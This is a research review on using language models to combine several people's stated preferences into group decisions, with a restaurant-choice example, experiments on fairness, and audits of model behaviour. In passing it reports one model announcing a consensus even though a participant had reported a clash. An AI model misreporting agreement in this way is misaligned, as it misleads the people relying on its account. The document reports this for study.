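*LLMs may enable direct democracy at scale*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that citizens write down what they care about and a language model combines the results. A reply suggests that if every written ballot has equal and capped influence, people will use theirs on the things that affect them most, since someone who complains about ten subjects would have little influence on each. Other commenters doubt that people would behave so sensibly, and warn that small errors in combining the texts could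 have grave consequences.

A cap on a written message's influence is hard to enforce, unlike a price in credits, because nobody can directly measure how much a paragraph influenced a model. A group could still test the cap from outside. If it decided that no message should outweigh more than four mild ones, for example, it could rewrite Dev's message in increasingly dramatic terms and check whether it ever defeats five. The cap limits what people can gain by lying, but it also limits how much Dev's real allergy can count, so its level matters. If one message could outweigh at most two mild ones, the three friends who slightly prefer Thai would defeat the allergy.

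### Rare and grave needs

Vote budgets serve Dev badly. Suppose each of the four friends has 16 credits to spend over four dinners, and the Thai restaurant is an option at only one. Dev spends all his credits against it and gets four votes. Ana, Ben and Cleo, who care equally about every dinner, each spend 4 credits on it and get two votes, so Thai wins by 6 to 4. If the 16 credits had to last for sixteen dinners, the other three would have only one vote each and Dev would win by 4 to 3. But if the Thai restaurant came up twice, he could buy only about 2.8 votes each time and would lose both.

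If there is only one dinner, the budget has no effect. Everyone has a reason to spend all of it, so each person gets four votes and Thai wins 12 to 4. Many decisions that people bring to a group chat are single decisions like this.

A more serious problem is that votes from a fixed budget show how much each concern matters to Dev relative to his other concerns, not relative to Ana's. If Ana cares about nothing this month except noodles on Friday, she can cast as many votes for noodles as Dev can against an allergic reaction. Someone with several serious problems has to divide the same budget among them, so each problem gets fewer votes than Ana's noodles. Quadratic voting is anonymous and rewards honesty fairly well because it treats everyone's concerns as equally important in total. That assumption is reasonable for lawmakers ranking bills, but not for people whose needs differ greatly.

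Groups can spare members from spending credits on grave needs by striking out harmful options first, as with plain votes, and using credits only to choose among the rest. Members can then gain again from claiming a grave need, without spending any credits, so the group has to limit such claims to needs that it can check or is willing to take on trust. Trust is probably enough among four friends. In a large consultation, somebody has to ask for evidence, which people who are ill or poor often find hardest to provide.

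## How people decide for a group when told needs and reasons

Scanlon thought that people in practice treat needs as more urgent than strong wishes. Researchers can test this by asking people to decide for others, keeping the numbers the same and changing only the reasons behind them.

### Grapefruit and avocados

Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, asked people to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados justly between two men, Jones and Smith, who cannot trade afterwards. Each respondent saw one version of the question. Three of the versions used the same numbers with different meanings.

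- Needs: doctors have found that Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of vitamin F from a grapefruit and none from an avocado, while Smith's gets 50 from either fruit. The men care only about the vitamin.
- Tastes: Jones loves grapefruit, will pay up to $1.00 a pound for it, and detests avocados. Smith likes both equally and will pay up to 50 cents a pound for either.
- Beliefs: Jones believes that a grapefruit contains 100 milligrams of vitamin F and an avocado none. Smith believes that each contains 50. Nobody knows the truth, and again the men care only about the vitamin.

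Respondents chose from five divisions. The table gives the percentage who chose each one, with Smith getting whatever Jones does not.

| Jones receives | Needs (163 people) | Tastes (122 people) | Beliefs (145 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 8 | 9 | 34 |
| 6 grapefruit | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 grapefruit | 82 | 28 | 51 |
| 9 grapefruit | 8 | 24 | 4 |
| 12 grapefruit | 2 | 35 | 7 |

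In the needs version, the least-misery rule gives Jones 8 grapefruit, so that each man gets 800 milligrams. The sum rule gives Jones all 12, because a grapefruit does him twice as much good as it does Smith. Hardly anyone chose the sum rule's division when the numbers stood for needs, but it was the most popular one when they stood for tastes.

A rule that uses only the numbers has to divide the fruit the same way both times. When people divide it differently, this is evidence against welfarism only if the prices the men would pay measure their welfare as well as the vitamins do, which a welfarist can deny.

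The gap widened when Yaari and Bar-Hillel cut Smith's figure from 50 to 20, which made him worse at absorbing the vitamin in the needs version and less keen on the fruit in the tastes version. Most respondents were willing to compensate him for poor absorption but not for weaker tastes. In the needs version, 82 percent of 146 people gave Jones only 4 grapefruit, so that each man got 400 milligrams. In the tastes version, only 6 percent of 102 people chose that division, and 47 percent gave Jones all the grapefruit.

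The participants still took tastes into account. Around nine in ten gave Smith all the avocados, which Jones detested. We can't infer from the experiment what they would have done about Dev's loathing of Thai food, because Smith only enjoys fruit less than Jones does and isn't made to eat anything he hates.

### How much a need can cost other people

Yaari and Bar-Hillel also tried a needs version in which Smith absorbs only 9.1 milligrams from each piece of fruit. The least-misery rule then leaves Jones with 2 grapefruit, and 38 percent of 52 people agreed with it. The others all chose divisions better for Jones.

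The three needs versions differ in how much Jones loses for each milligram Smith gains from a grapefruit. Jones loses 2 milligrams when Smith absorbs 50 milligrams per fruit, 5 when Smith absorbs 20, and about 11 when Smith absorbs 9.1. Most people accepted a loss of 2 or 5, and most rejected a loss of 11. The group given the last version was small, so the exact share is uncertain, but the drop in acceptance is large.

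Most respondents seem to have given priority to the greater need up to a limit, which neither of the two standard rules does. The sum rule never gives Smith an extra milligram if Jones would lose more than one, while the least-misery rule gives Smith more however much Jones loses, as long as Smith is worse off.

The experiment doesn't support applying the limit to the restaurant and concluding that Dev's allergy should outweigh perhaps thirty or forty mild preferences, but not a hundred. Jones bore the whole burden alone, and people might or might not accept a higher total burden if it were spread thinly over many friends.

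Yaari and Bar-Hillel considered whether a rule could account for reasons by labeling each problem "need" or "taste". They thought this would work for invented problems but not for most real ones. A sculptor who requires very expensive materials could be said to have a need, a taste or a productive skill. A model that sorts the friends' messages into needs and preferences would face the same difficulty, and its choice of label could determine the group's dinner.

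People can choose differently in two cases that both involve needs. In another version, Jones needs vitamin F from grapefruit but can only use it if he also eats some avocado, and Smith needs only vitamin G, which is found in avocados. The two men can end up with exactly the same amounts of useful vitamin as in the first needs version. This time 38 percent of 110 people chose the sum rule's outcome, up from 2 percent, and the share choosing the least-misery outcome fell from 82 to 37 percent. A likely reason is that grapefruit are now useless to Smith, so he loses nothing when Jones gets all of them, and the sum rule then splits the avocados equally. A welfarist could again object that a milligram of one vitamin may not be worth a milligram of another.

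Most respondents were between 18 and 23 and found the question at the end of their university entrance exam, so they may have treated it as a puzzle with a correct answer. This is less worrying because Yaari and Bar-Hillel got similar answers from lecture audiences in a relaxed setting. A more important limit for written statements is that respondents had no reason to doubt Smith's metabolism, because doctors had established the needs and Yaari and Bar-Hillel deliberately set aside the possibility of lying. Four hundred residents reading each other's claims of hardship would have some reason for doubt.

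### One drink for two guests

Friends who choose a restaurant all get the same one, unlike fruit that is divided between Jones and Smith. In *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020) studied such shared choices with American participants recruited online. They asked each participant to imagine being a hotel manager who serves one drink to two guests, Archie and Ben. The guests have said how much they would enjoy each of four drinks, as in this example.

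| | Drink 1 | Drink 2 | Drink 3 | Drink 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One guest | 3 | 5 | 4 | 12 |
| The other guest | 4 | 8 | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 13 | 15 | 14 |

Somebody following the sum rule picks drink 3, and somebody following the least-misery rule picks drink 2. Somebody who mainly wants the guests to be equally happy picks drink 1, and somebody who wants one guest to be as happy as possible picks drink 4. Each participant made 20 choices of this kind, and Gates and colleagues calculated which of the four aims best explained the choices.

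The least-misery rule best described 83 percent of the participants, and the sum rule 3 percent. When a robot manager served the drinks, the least-misery rule still described the most participants, between 63 and 83 percent depending on whether the guests were friends, strangers or neither. Gates and colleagues found no significant difference between the versions, but with about 35 people in each, they could easily have missed a modest difference.

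The result looks inconsistent with the tastes version of the fruit problem, in which only 28 percent chose the least-misery division. Gates and colleagues suspect that people think differently when one person's gain is another's loss. The trade-offs may also have differed in size. Choosing drink 2 over drink 3 takes 3 points from one guest and gives the other 1, the sort of trade-off that most people accepted for Smith's vitamins. Gates and colleagues chose to leave out extreme trade-offs, and they expect that people would turn to the sum rule if equality required a large enough loss.

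In a second experiment, participants served the same two guests two or three times and seemed to keep a running total of each guest's points. Serving drink 2 twice gives the guests 10 and 16 points, while serving drink 3 once and drink 4 once gives them 16 and 13, so the less happy guest ends up with 13 points instead of 10. With two rounds, the least-misery rule applied to the totals best described 87 percent of participants, though there were only 24 of them. Friends who eat out every week might therefore accept a dinner that one of them dislikes, if the model keeps track of whose turn it is. They would be less likely to accept a dinner that ignores someone's allergy, because a good dinner the next week doesn't make up for that.

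### Three or more people

Both experiments had only two recipients, so neither could show how people weigh a majority's mild preference against a minority's strong one. The nearest evidence comes from research on group recommender systems, which suggest films or music to several people at once. Du notes that these systems commonly combine their users' ratings by a fixed rule.

In 2004 Judith Masthoff gave people the ratings of three television viewers and asked which clips the three should watch together. The choices resembled the sum rule, the least-misery rule, and a mixture of the two that removes any clip somebody would hate and then adds up the ratings. In a second experiment she asked how satisfied people would be with various sequences. They cared more than she had expected about each viewer getting to see a favourite clip, even when another viewer would hate it. In two later user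 studies, Francesco Barile and colleagues compared such rules and found that the best one depended on how the group's preferences were distributed. Explaining the rule did not improve people's opinion of the result.

The mixture is much like ruling out any restaurant where somebody cannot safely eat and then voting. Other research supports similar combinations. In a 1987 study by Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, which Gates and colleagues mention, participants chose how to distribute income without knowing which income would be theirs. They preferred to maximize the average while guaranteeing everybody a minimum. Many people therefore seem to use something like the sum rule above a floor, although these studies don't establish where the floor should be.

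People also become more cautious when a decision could hurt somebody. In *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence* (2016), participants read how a committee had voted on a set of arguments and said whether the committee should accept the conclusion or declare itself undecided. The conclusions included banning a football player for three games and having the government stock up on flu drugs. *Pareto Optimality and Strategy Proofness in Group Argument Evaluation (Extended Version)* (2016) cites evidence that people prefer more conservative ways of combining votes when the outcome may harm a person. Such caution breaks May's neutrality condition, as does the supermajority that some juries need to convict.

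### Choosing what nobody prefers

When Jones and Smith held different beliefs, 34 percent of Yaari and Bar-Hillel's respondents split all the fruit equally between them. This split violates the Pareto condition, because both men would prefer that Jones get 8 grapefruit and Smith the rest of the fruit. Each believes that division would raise his intake from 600 to 800 milligrams.

But the men's agreement is spurious, because no single belief about the fruit would make the exchange good for both. The fruit contains a fixed amount of vitamin F, and nothing in this version suggests that the men absorb it differently, so one can get more only if the other gets less. In the needs version, the equal split really was worse for both men than the 8-grapefruit division, and only 8 percent chose it. This is roughly what we would expect if many people accept the proviso that a unanimous preference binds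 a group only when some shared belief would justify it.

Yaari and Bar-Hillel discuss whether enforcing the equal split is coercion. One defence is that a moral Jones would refuse the exchange because he believes it would cut Smith's vitamins by a third. The obvious reply is that Jones has no duty to protect Smith from beliefs that Jones finds absurd.

In a case meant to remove the issue of coercion, 62 people were asked about a will. Jacob has left $1,000 to two sons who don't speak to each other. Reuben believes the estate is worth $1,200, and Simeon believes it is worth $800. The friend who divides it can give each son $500, or give Reuben $600 and Simeon $400, so that each receives what he thinks is half. Neither division is better for both sons. Of the respondents, 52 percent chose $500 each and 48 percent chose the unequal division.

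Some people also reject the Pareto condition when nobody is mistaken. Herreiner and Puppe (2007) designed a questionnaire partly to see what people do when fairness conflicts with that condition. According to Gates and colleagues, respondents in one problem preferred a division worth 45 to each of three people over one worth 48, 60 and 52. In another, they left an item undistributed so that two people would have 49 and 48 instead of 49 and 53.

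Gates and colleagues suggest that respondents may have missed the better division in the first problem because they had to add up the values of four items for three people. That explanation is less plausible for the item that nobody received. In that case, respondents may have wanted the two people to get the same number of items.

These respondents were imposing equality on other people. If the recipients cared enough about being equal, 48, 60 and 52 would not be better for all of them, and the Pareto condition would not require it. So the results give little reason to let a model overrule a group that unanimously prefers an unequal result, but good reason to ask the members whether they mind the inequality.

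### Which differences people think should count

None of these experiments tests anonymity by exchanging the recipients' names. Yaari and Bar-Hillel assume a form of anonymity in which it makes no difference who is listed first. They then describe each person only by features that might justify an unequal division, and they find six kinds in the philosophical literature: needs, tastes, beliefs, existing possessions, effort or contribution, and rights. A group would have to write a similar list before testing a model for anonymity.

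Surveys suggest that effort would be on most people's lists. Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, report that people attach overwhelming importance to the causes of income differences, holding individuals responsible for effort but thinking they deserve compensation for luck. People who think this way would agree with Blackorby and colleagues, who want the anonymity axiom to swap people's hard work along with their welfare.

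In *Mr. Fairmind Is Post-Welfarist*, Schokkaert concludes from earlier surveys that popular opinions about justice conflict sharply with welfarism and fit newer work in social choice theory better. Popular opinion doesn't simply favour the worst-off either, since Schokkaert and Tarroux find that a large fraction of people reject the transfer principle. Under this standard axiom, moving income from a richer person to a poorer one is an improvement as long as the poorer person doesn't end up the richer of the two.

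People who agree that effort matters still disagree about what counts as effort and how much of an outcome it explains, so their agreement does little to settle a group decision. If Ana has organised the last five dinners, Ben may think she has earned the choice of restaurant, while Cleo thinks Ana just enjoys organising them.

### Outsiders and members

Ben and Cleo would also have to eat at the restaurant, unlike the people who divided Jones and Smith's fruit. To approximate a group member's position, Gates and colleagues told 33 participants that they were one of the two guests, but not which one. The least-misery rule now best described the choices of only 48 percent of them. In the pooled analysis of everyone's choices, the least-misery and sum rules fit about equally well.

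This is surprising, because somebody who might end up with the bad drink has a selfish reason to avoid it. The participants' comments suggest that some saw the choice as a gamble or a gift. One wrote that "one of us might as well be very happy", whereas people who chose for others more often used words like "fair" and "balanced". Nobody received a drink, so participants risked nothing by gambling. Schokkaert and Tarroux likewise conclude from their survey that people's preferences behind a veil of ignorance differ from those they have as social planners. *Whose impartiality?* (Aguiar, Becker and Miller, 2010) treats the two as separate routes to impartiality.

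Real members usually know which guest they are. Schokkaert and Tarroux describe an experiment in Buenos Aires in which researchers surveyed 1,060 people and told a random subset where they stood in the income distribution. Those who learned that they were poorer than they had thought tended to demand more redistribution. Dev may sincerely believe that a group should always protect its worst-off member, and Ana that it should do what suits the most members, partly because of where each will be sitting.

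In most of these experiments, the participants are outsiders to the group, as is a language model that reads the friends' messages. Their judgments are therefore a useful guide to what an impartial helper might do, but they don't replace the members' consent. Even if many strangers favour the least-misery rule, that doesn't answer Du's question of who may choose the rule.

### What a popular judgment is evidence for

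Schokkaert and Tarroux point out that a view of justice doesn't become right because most people hold it, but they still see three uses for surveys. A theory of justice needs enough public support to be put into practice in a democracy. People who think the majority is wrong need to know what it believes to persuade it. And a comfortable position in society may bias the intuitions of a philosopher or economist, so other people's judgments are a useful check. Gaertner and Schokkaert, in *Empirical Social Choice*, go further and argue that no theory of justice can be applied to the real world without such evidence.

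Yaari and Bar-Hillel similarly wanted theorists to state axioms, work out which rules satisfy them, compare those rules with people's considered judgments, and revise the axioms if the conflict is serious. They added that at some point theorists must keep the theory and give up the judgments that still conflict with it.

Their data include a judgment that people probably should give up. In the beliefs version, 51 percent gave Jones 8 grapefruit, mostly because each man would then believe he was getting 800 milligrams. But if Jones is right about the fruit, Smith gets only 400, and if Smith is right, Jones gets only 400. The division seems to equalize only two numbers that come from incompatible beliefs. Most of a group of 44 economists and graduate students made the same choice, even though they had several weeks to think about it.

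Popular judgments can also reflect mistakes about facts. East Germans seem to want more redistribution than West Germans, but Schokkaert and Tarroux cite research that traces the difference to how much inequality each group thinks there is. Both groups consider about the same amount of inequality acceptable. Similarly, friends who disagree about whether Dev should get his way may agree on the principle and differ only about how bad his evening would be. A model could ask them whether they disagree about the principle or about his evening.

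Respondents' training also matters. In two experiments that Gates and colleagues discuss, economics students chose the highest total more often than other students did. Gaertner (2011), in *A Questionnaire-Experimental Study of Equity Evaluations Over Time*, adds that most studies cover only one point in time, so they can't show whether people would give the same answers years later.

How the question is put may matter most for a group that wants to agree on a principle before a model applies it. According to Gates and colleagues, Hurley and colleagues repeated the fruit experiment in 2011 with some of the options described in words, such as making the total amount of vitamin as large as possible. People then chose the sum rule more often than when they saw the quantities, apparently because they didn't realise what the descriptions implied. When they saw both, their answers were closer to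 those based on quantities alone. Friends who vote for "whatever makes us happiest overall" may therefore be voting for dinners they would reject. They would do better to look at a few worked examples, including one in which the total is highest but Dev cannot eat.

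## How language models combine the preferences of several people

Researchers have also asked language models to make decisions for groups, but in most of these tasks the members supply ratings, not written statements. Ratings are enough to work out which rule a model's choices resemble and how steady those choices are, but not whether the model gives proper weight to a need such as an allergy.

### When two reasonable rules disagree

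Du's August 2026 audit used 2,000 profiles, each with two users' ratings of five options. Du generated half at random, with whole-number ratings from 0 to 10, and took the other half from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. In 1,200 profiles, the sum rule and the least-misery rule picked different options.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| The other user | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
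| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lowest rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The sum rule picks C and the least-misery rule picks D. Compared with D, C gives the other user 5 more points and "you" 3 fewer.

Du gave every profile to three models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, with three different instructions.

- Unspecified: the user just asks for a joint recommendation.
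- Kept by the user: the model should not decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, and should consult the user if reasonable approaches lead to different options.
- Handed to the model: the model may choose any reasonable way to combine the preferences, and should recommend an option and briefly explain its approach.

The table gives the share of the 1,200 conflicting profiles in which the model committed to one option without asking anything first.

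| | Unspecified | Kept by the user | Handed to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.3% | 0.08% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 96.1% | 0% | 100% |

The 0.08 percent is a single response. The models follow a clear instruction about who chooses the rule, but without one they nearly always choose it themselves. Friends who ask for a restaurant without saying who should choose the rule will usually get a name, even if another reasonable rule would have picked the other restaurant.

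When users kept the choice, the models almost always explained which approach led to which option and asked which one to use. They usually did make a recommendation when the users agreed. In 400 control profiles where both users had the same favourite, GPT-5.6 Sol recommended it every time under the same instruction, Claude Sonnet 5 in 98.5 percent of cases and Qwen 3.6 Plus in 82.8 percent. When Qwen asked a question instead, it didn't violate the Pareto condition, because it hadn't chosen a worse option, but it wasted the time of two people who agreed.

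In another 400 profiles, the users had different favourites but the two rules picked the same option. GPT-5.6 Sol committed to an option in 1 percent of these profiles, Qwen in 20.3 percent and Claude in 65.3 percent. GPT's low rate is defensible, because two rules can agree while a third rule, such as majority voting among larger groups, would pick something else.

### Which rule the choices resemble

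When a model committed to an option on a conflicting profile, it nearly always picked either the sum rule's option or the least-misery rule's. The table shows how often models picked the sum rule's option.

| | Random ratings, unspecified | Random ratings, handed over | Film ratings, unspecified | Film ratings, handed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
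| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

In the printed example, when the user left the choice to the model, GPT and Qwen recommended C and Claude recommended D. Two people with the same ratings can therefore get different answers if they use different apps.

The differences within each row are almost as large. GPT seems to follow the sum rule consistently on random ratings but to choose at random on film ratings. The two sets of ratings differ in scale and pattern, and Du doesn't isolate which matters. Giving the models authority to choose moved Claude and Qwen towards the sum rule, but it moved GPT away from it on random ratings. That instruction also asked for an explanation, so the change may not be due to the authority alone.

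Most people in the hotel experiment by Gates and colleagues followed the least-misery rule. Of the three models, only Claude tended to follow it, and not on every set of ratings. But random ratings often contain extreme trade-offs, which the hotel experiment lacked, so a fair comparison would give people and models the same sets of ratings.

Du also sent 250 of the conflicting profiles to each model twice, using the same prompt, which did not mention the rule. The second choice differed from the first in 8.0 percent of cases for GPT, 20.4 percent for Claude and 10.0 percent for Qwen. If all profiles were equally uncertain, Claude's rate would mean that it picks its usual option about 88 percent of the time. Presenting the same numbers as ratings of restaurants or trips changed between 14 and 24 percent of the choices.

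The models behave more like a random choice between two rules, with odds that depend on the model, the ratings and how the user phrases the question. Because their answers vary this much, they don't define an aggregation rule in the strict sense.

### Carrying out a rule that the group has picked

Poor arithmetic doesn't explain these results. When Du told the models to apply either the sum rule or the least-misery rule to 250 conflicting profiles, they picked the right option in all 1,500 trials.

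Those trials involved only ten ratings each. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*, tested harder cases on four much smaller models that can run on a personal computer. They invented 1,000 groups of two, four or eight members who had rated between 5 and 50 items. For each group, they described one rule in words and asked the model to apply it. The rules were the sum rule, the least-misery rule, approval voting (the item with the most ratings above a threshold wins) and "most pleasure" (the item with the single highest rating wins).

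The best model, Microsoft's Phi-4, was nearly perfect with up to 80 ratings and got steadily worse beyond that. For groups with 50 items, it found a correct winner only 57 percent of the time. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised this to 85 percent, while asking for an explanation made almost no difference. Across all four models, accuracy was lowest for the least-misery rule, at 58 percent.

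The layout of the ratings also affected accuracy. With 200 ratings, Phi-4 was right in 53 percent of cases when the prompt listed them item by item, but in only 24 percent when it listed them person by person, as they would arrive in a group chat. Larger models may do better, but a group that has ratings and has agreed on a rule doesn't need a language model to apply it, because a spreadsheet can calculate the result reliably.

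A model could also help pick the rule. Du describes later work by Waterschoot and colleagues in which a model chooses among candidate rules by predicting how fair and satisfying people will find each result. Du also cites their finding that when nobody specifies a rule, a model's explanation doesn't always match its recommendation. So if a model says it maximised everyone's total satisfaction, the group should check the total.

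### Fairness as people and models see it

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave four models from 2024 the division problems that Herreiner and Puppe had designed for people, again with preferences stated as numbers. In one problem, three people, here called Ana, Ben and Cleo, share three items and 5 units of money. They value the items as follows.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
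|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Ben | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Cleo | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Suppose Ana gets item 1, Ben item 2 and Cleo item 3. If Ben also gets the money, each person's share is worth 45 to them. If Cleo gets it instead, the division is envy-free, meaning that nobody prefers someone else's share to their own. Without the money, Cleo would prefer Ana's item, which she values at 50, to her own.

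Of the people who solved this problem, 55.1 percent chose the division that made everyone equal and 12.7 percent chose the envy-free division. GPT-4o proposed the equal division in 8 of 100 attempts and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 never did. The models' explanations suggest this is because they often hand out items one at a time to whoever values each most, which seldom makes everyone equal.

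When Hosseini and Khanna offered a short list of finished divisions instead, GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal one more than 60 percent of the time in each of five problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly did so too. Gemini and Llama still hardly ever picked it. GPT-4o had therefore failed to propose equal divisions at least partly because it did not find them. The friends choosing between two restaurants also have a short list, so this version of the test is closer to their situation.

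In nine of the ten problems, some other division would have made somebody better off and nobody worse off than the most equal one. A model that chooses the other division differs from the people but doesn't obviously do worse, unless the recipients mind the inequality. This justification is weaker in the problem with the money, where the equal division wastes nothing.

Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, asked newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, to judge a division as one of its recipients. The model is one of four pirates who share ten items of treasure. It is told what each item is worth to it and has to say whether it finds its share acceptable. In one example, its share is worth $73 out of a total of $236, which is more than a quarter. They compared the models' answers with those of 150 people, mostly from the United States and Canada, who had judged the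 same shares.

The models gave the same answer as the matching person in 55 to 67 percent of cases, and the models with the most advanced reasoning did no better than the small ones. Most models were stricter than people. People accepted 86 percent of the shares that met moderate standards of fairness when they could see everybody's bundle, while GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 19 percent. But the models accepted a swap that left both pirates at least as well off more than 80 percent of the time, compared with less than half the time for people. Many people also accepted a swap that helped another pirate at their own expense, which most models never did.

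The wording of the question seems to determine which standard the models apply. Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three models. When asked whether a share was acceptable, the models usually checked whether it was a fair fraction of the total or whether anyone else had a better one. When asked whether to swap, they mostly considered only their own gain.

These results suggest that a model speaking for an absent group member could reject a compromise that the member would have accepted. They are weaker evidence about how a model would decide for the whole group. The treasure problems also leave out need and merit, as Han and colleagues acknowledge, so they don't test whether a model would take something like an allergy into account.

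### Requests and needs in writing

Yang and colleagues tested how models handle conflicting instructions written as text. Several employees each send the model a request, every employee has a stated authority level from 1 to 10, and the model lists the requests it will carry out. They score the list out of 100, deducting points for accepting a request that should have lost and for rejecting one that should have won. Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each scored 96.9. GPT-5.2 scored 57.1, while the older GPT-5.1 scored 94.5.

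One of their checks bears on whether a model would follow Cleo just because she writes "I am the director". In 368 scenarios they showed job titles beside the authority levels, then reversed the usual order so that the most junior title had the most authority. They told the models in the prompt that authority followed responsibility for the task, not the title. Three of the four models did as well as before. The share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the right requests correctly fell from 70.3 to 63.6 percent, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the drop was 0.9 to 12.5 points. It apparently gave some weight to seniority despite the instruction.

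Models can also fail before they have to decide how to weigh people's preferences. When Yang and colleagues asked models to schedule a meeting, the best one succeeded in about 80 percent of cases. They then reran the task with four models, keeping the participants' constraints the same but letting one organiser speak for everybody, and success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. So the models had trouble keeping track of what each of several people had said, apart from any trouble with the scheduling itself. Llama 3 70B once announced a consensus although one participant had explicitly reported a clash. If the friends' model misses Dev's message in this way, neither the sum rule nor the least-misery rule can take his preferences into account.

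Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, studied a model that reads several travellers' needs, such as budget limits, diets and difficulty walking, and scores a finished travel plan out of ten. They wrote 60 plans for groups of two, three, five or eight travellers and made 55 altered versions of each. These versions changed the order or phrasing but kept every fact, including whose needs the plan met, so a fair judge would give all 55 the same score.

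Changing only which traveller the plan discussed first raised Gemini 3 Flash's score for one plan from 3.5 to 5.5. DeepSeek V4 Flash's score for the same plan ranged from 3.5 to 8.3 across five orders. For the better plans with eight travellers, the variance in scores was about 2.6 times as large across altered versions as across repeats of the identical text.

Zheng and colleagues attribute part of this to unstable weights. A judge who gives one score to a plan for several people has to decide, if only implicitly, how much each person counts, and may decide differently on each reading. If the four friends each have a weight of 0.25, the Thai restaurant scores 4.5 (the average of 6, 6, 6 and 0) and the Italian scores 5.25. If Dev's weight falls to 0.10 and the others' rise to 0.30, Thai wins by 5.4 to 5.1. The Thai score changes six times as much as the Italian one because the friends' ratings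 of Thai differ much more. With the other three weighted equally, Thai wins whenever Dev's weight is below one seventh.

Zheng and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the weights of n people always add up to 1 and wobble in the same way for everybody. The variance that this adds to the score is

n² / (n − 1) × (variance of one person's weight) × (variance of satisfaction across the people).

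It is zero if the weights are fixed or if everyone is equally satisfied. Unstable weights are therefore most harmful in decisions like the one the friends face, where an option is fine for most people but terrible for one person.

Their solution is to fix the weights before the model evaluates any plan. Software uses the travellers' requests to give more weight to people whose needs are harder to meet, and a model then scores each traveller's satisfaction separately. In a simplified illustration, a traveller with four firm requirements gets a weight of 0.67, one with two gets 0.24, and one with none gets 0.09. A plan that serves the first traveller badly scores 0.72 out of 1 with equal weights and 0.55 with these weights.

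The evidence for fixing the weights is mixed. Zheng and colleagues found that shifting weights explained only 2 to 7 percent of the variance in Gemini's scores, so most of the instability came from judging how satisfied each traveller would be. Fixed weights lowered the variance for groups of eight from 0.96 to 0.75 but made little difference for smaller groups. The results were better when they used the scores to train a travel planner. Training on an ordinary judge's scores improved the planner's average result for the group but made it less fair than the untrained version (46.4 against 48.1 on a fairness scale). Training with the fixed weights improved both measures, though fairness rose only to 49.8.

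A group also fixes the weights first if it agrees on a principle for weighing stakes before it sees who will win. But the way Zheng and colleagues set the weights could reward people for making demands. If Ana insists on a window table, a quiet room, a short walk and a vegetarian menu, a simple count gives her more weight than Dev, who has one allergy. Their method also scores how restrictive each requirement is, but this prevents the problem only if the software scores an allergy far above a window table.

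### Separating bias from attention to need

Suppose a model reads the friends' messages in the order Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dev and picks the Italian restaurant. It may have done so because of the allergy or because of something irrelevant. The friends could find out by making four changes to the messages, one at a time, and asking again after each.

- Exchange only the names: "Ana" and "Dev" trade places wherever they occur, so the allergy message now comes from Ana. The texts and their order stay the same.
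- Move the need: Ana's message now mentions the allergy and a preference for Italian, and Dev's says that he slightly prefers Thai. Each keeps their own name, place in the order and style of writing.
- Reword the need: Dev gives exactly the same facts in flatter language.
- Remove the need: Dev writes only that he slightly prefers Italian.

A model that responds to the need answers Italian after each of the first three changes and Thai after the last. The table shows the answers of seven imaginary models, each responding to only one thing.

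| What decides the answer | Original | Names exchanged | Need moved | Need reworded | Need removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone's serious need | Italian | Italian | Italian | Italian | Thai |
| The number of votes | Thai | Thai | Thai | Thai | Thai |
| A liking for Italian restaurants | Italian | Italian | Italian | Italian | Italian |
| Whatever Dev wants | Italian | Thai | Thai | Italian | Italian |
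| Serious needs, but only Dev's | Italian | Thai | Thai | Italian | Thai |
| Whatever the last message asks for | Italian | Italian | Thai | Italian | Italian |
| Dramatic wording | Italian | Italian | Italian | Thai | Thai |

Swapping names tests anonymity, but a model can pass this test and still accept a need only when it comes last or when a fluent writer describes it. Moving the need to another person's statement and changing nothing else reveals these faults. Rewording the need reveals whether a model judges intensity by tone.

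Of the four changes, only removing the need should affect the answer. Without this change, a model that always picks Italian would look perfectly fair, and so would one that counts votes and ignores the allergy. Removing the need also distinguishes a model that always follows Dev's preferences from one that takes only Dev's needs seriously.

The model's answers vary by chance, which complicates the test. If a model picks Italian 90 percent of the time, two sets of 50 runs with identical messages can easily differ by up to 12 percentage points. With 200 runs in each set, this falls to about 6 points. The friends should therefore compare any change in the answers with the difference between repeated runs of the original messages. They should also shuffle the order of the messages and options, since models' sensitivity to names, order and labels is a known fault.

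Rewording a message without changing its content is hard because tone is sometimes evidence. "Peanuts don't really agree with me" is calmer than "I have a severe peanut allergy", but it also describes a less serious condition. Zheng and colleagues kept their altered plans faithful by first extracting a list of facts and then rewriting only from that list. The same method would work for members' messages if the list included severity, such as "needed hospital treatment last time". People who haven't seen the model's answers could then check whether the two versions describe an equally serious need.

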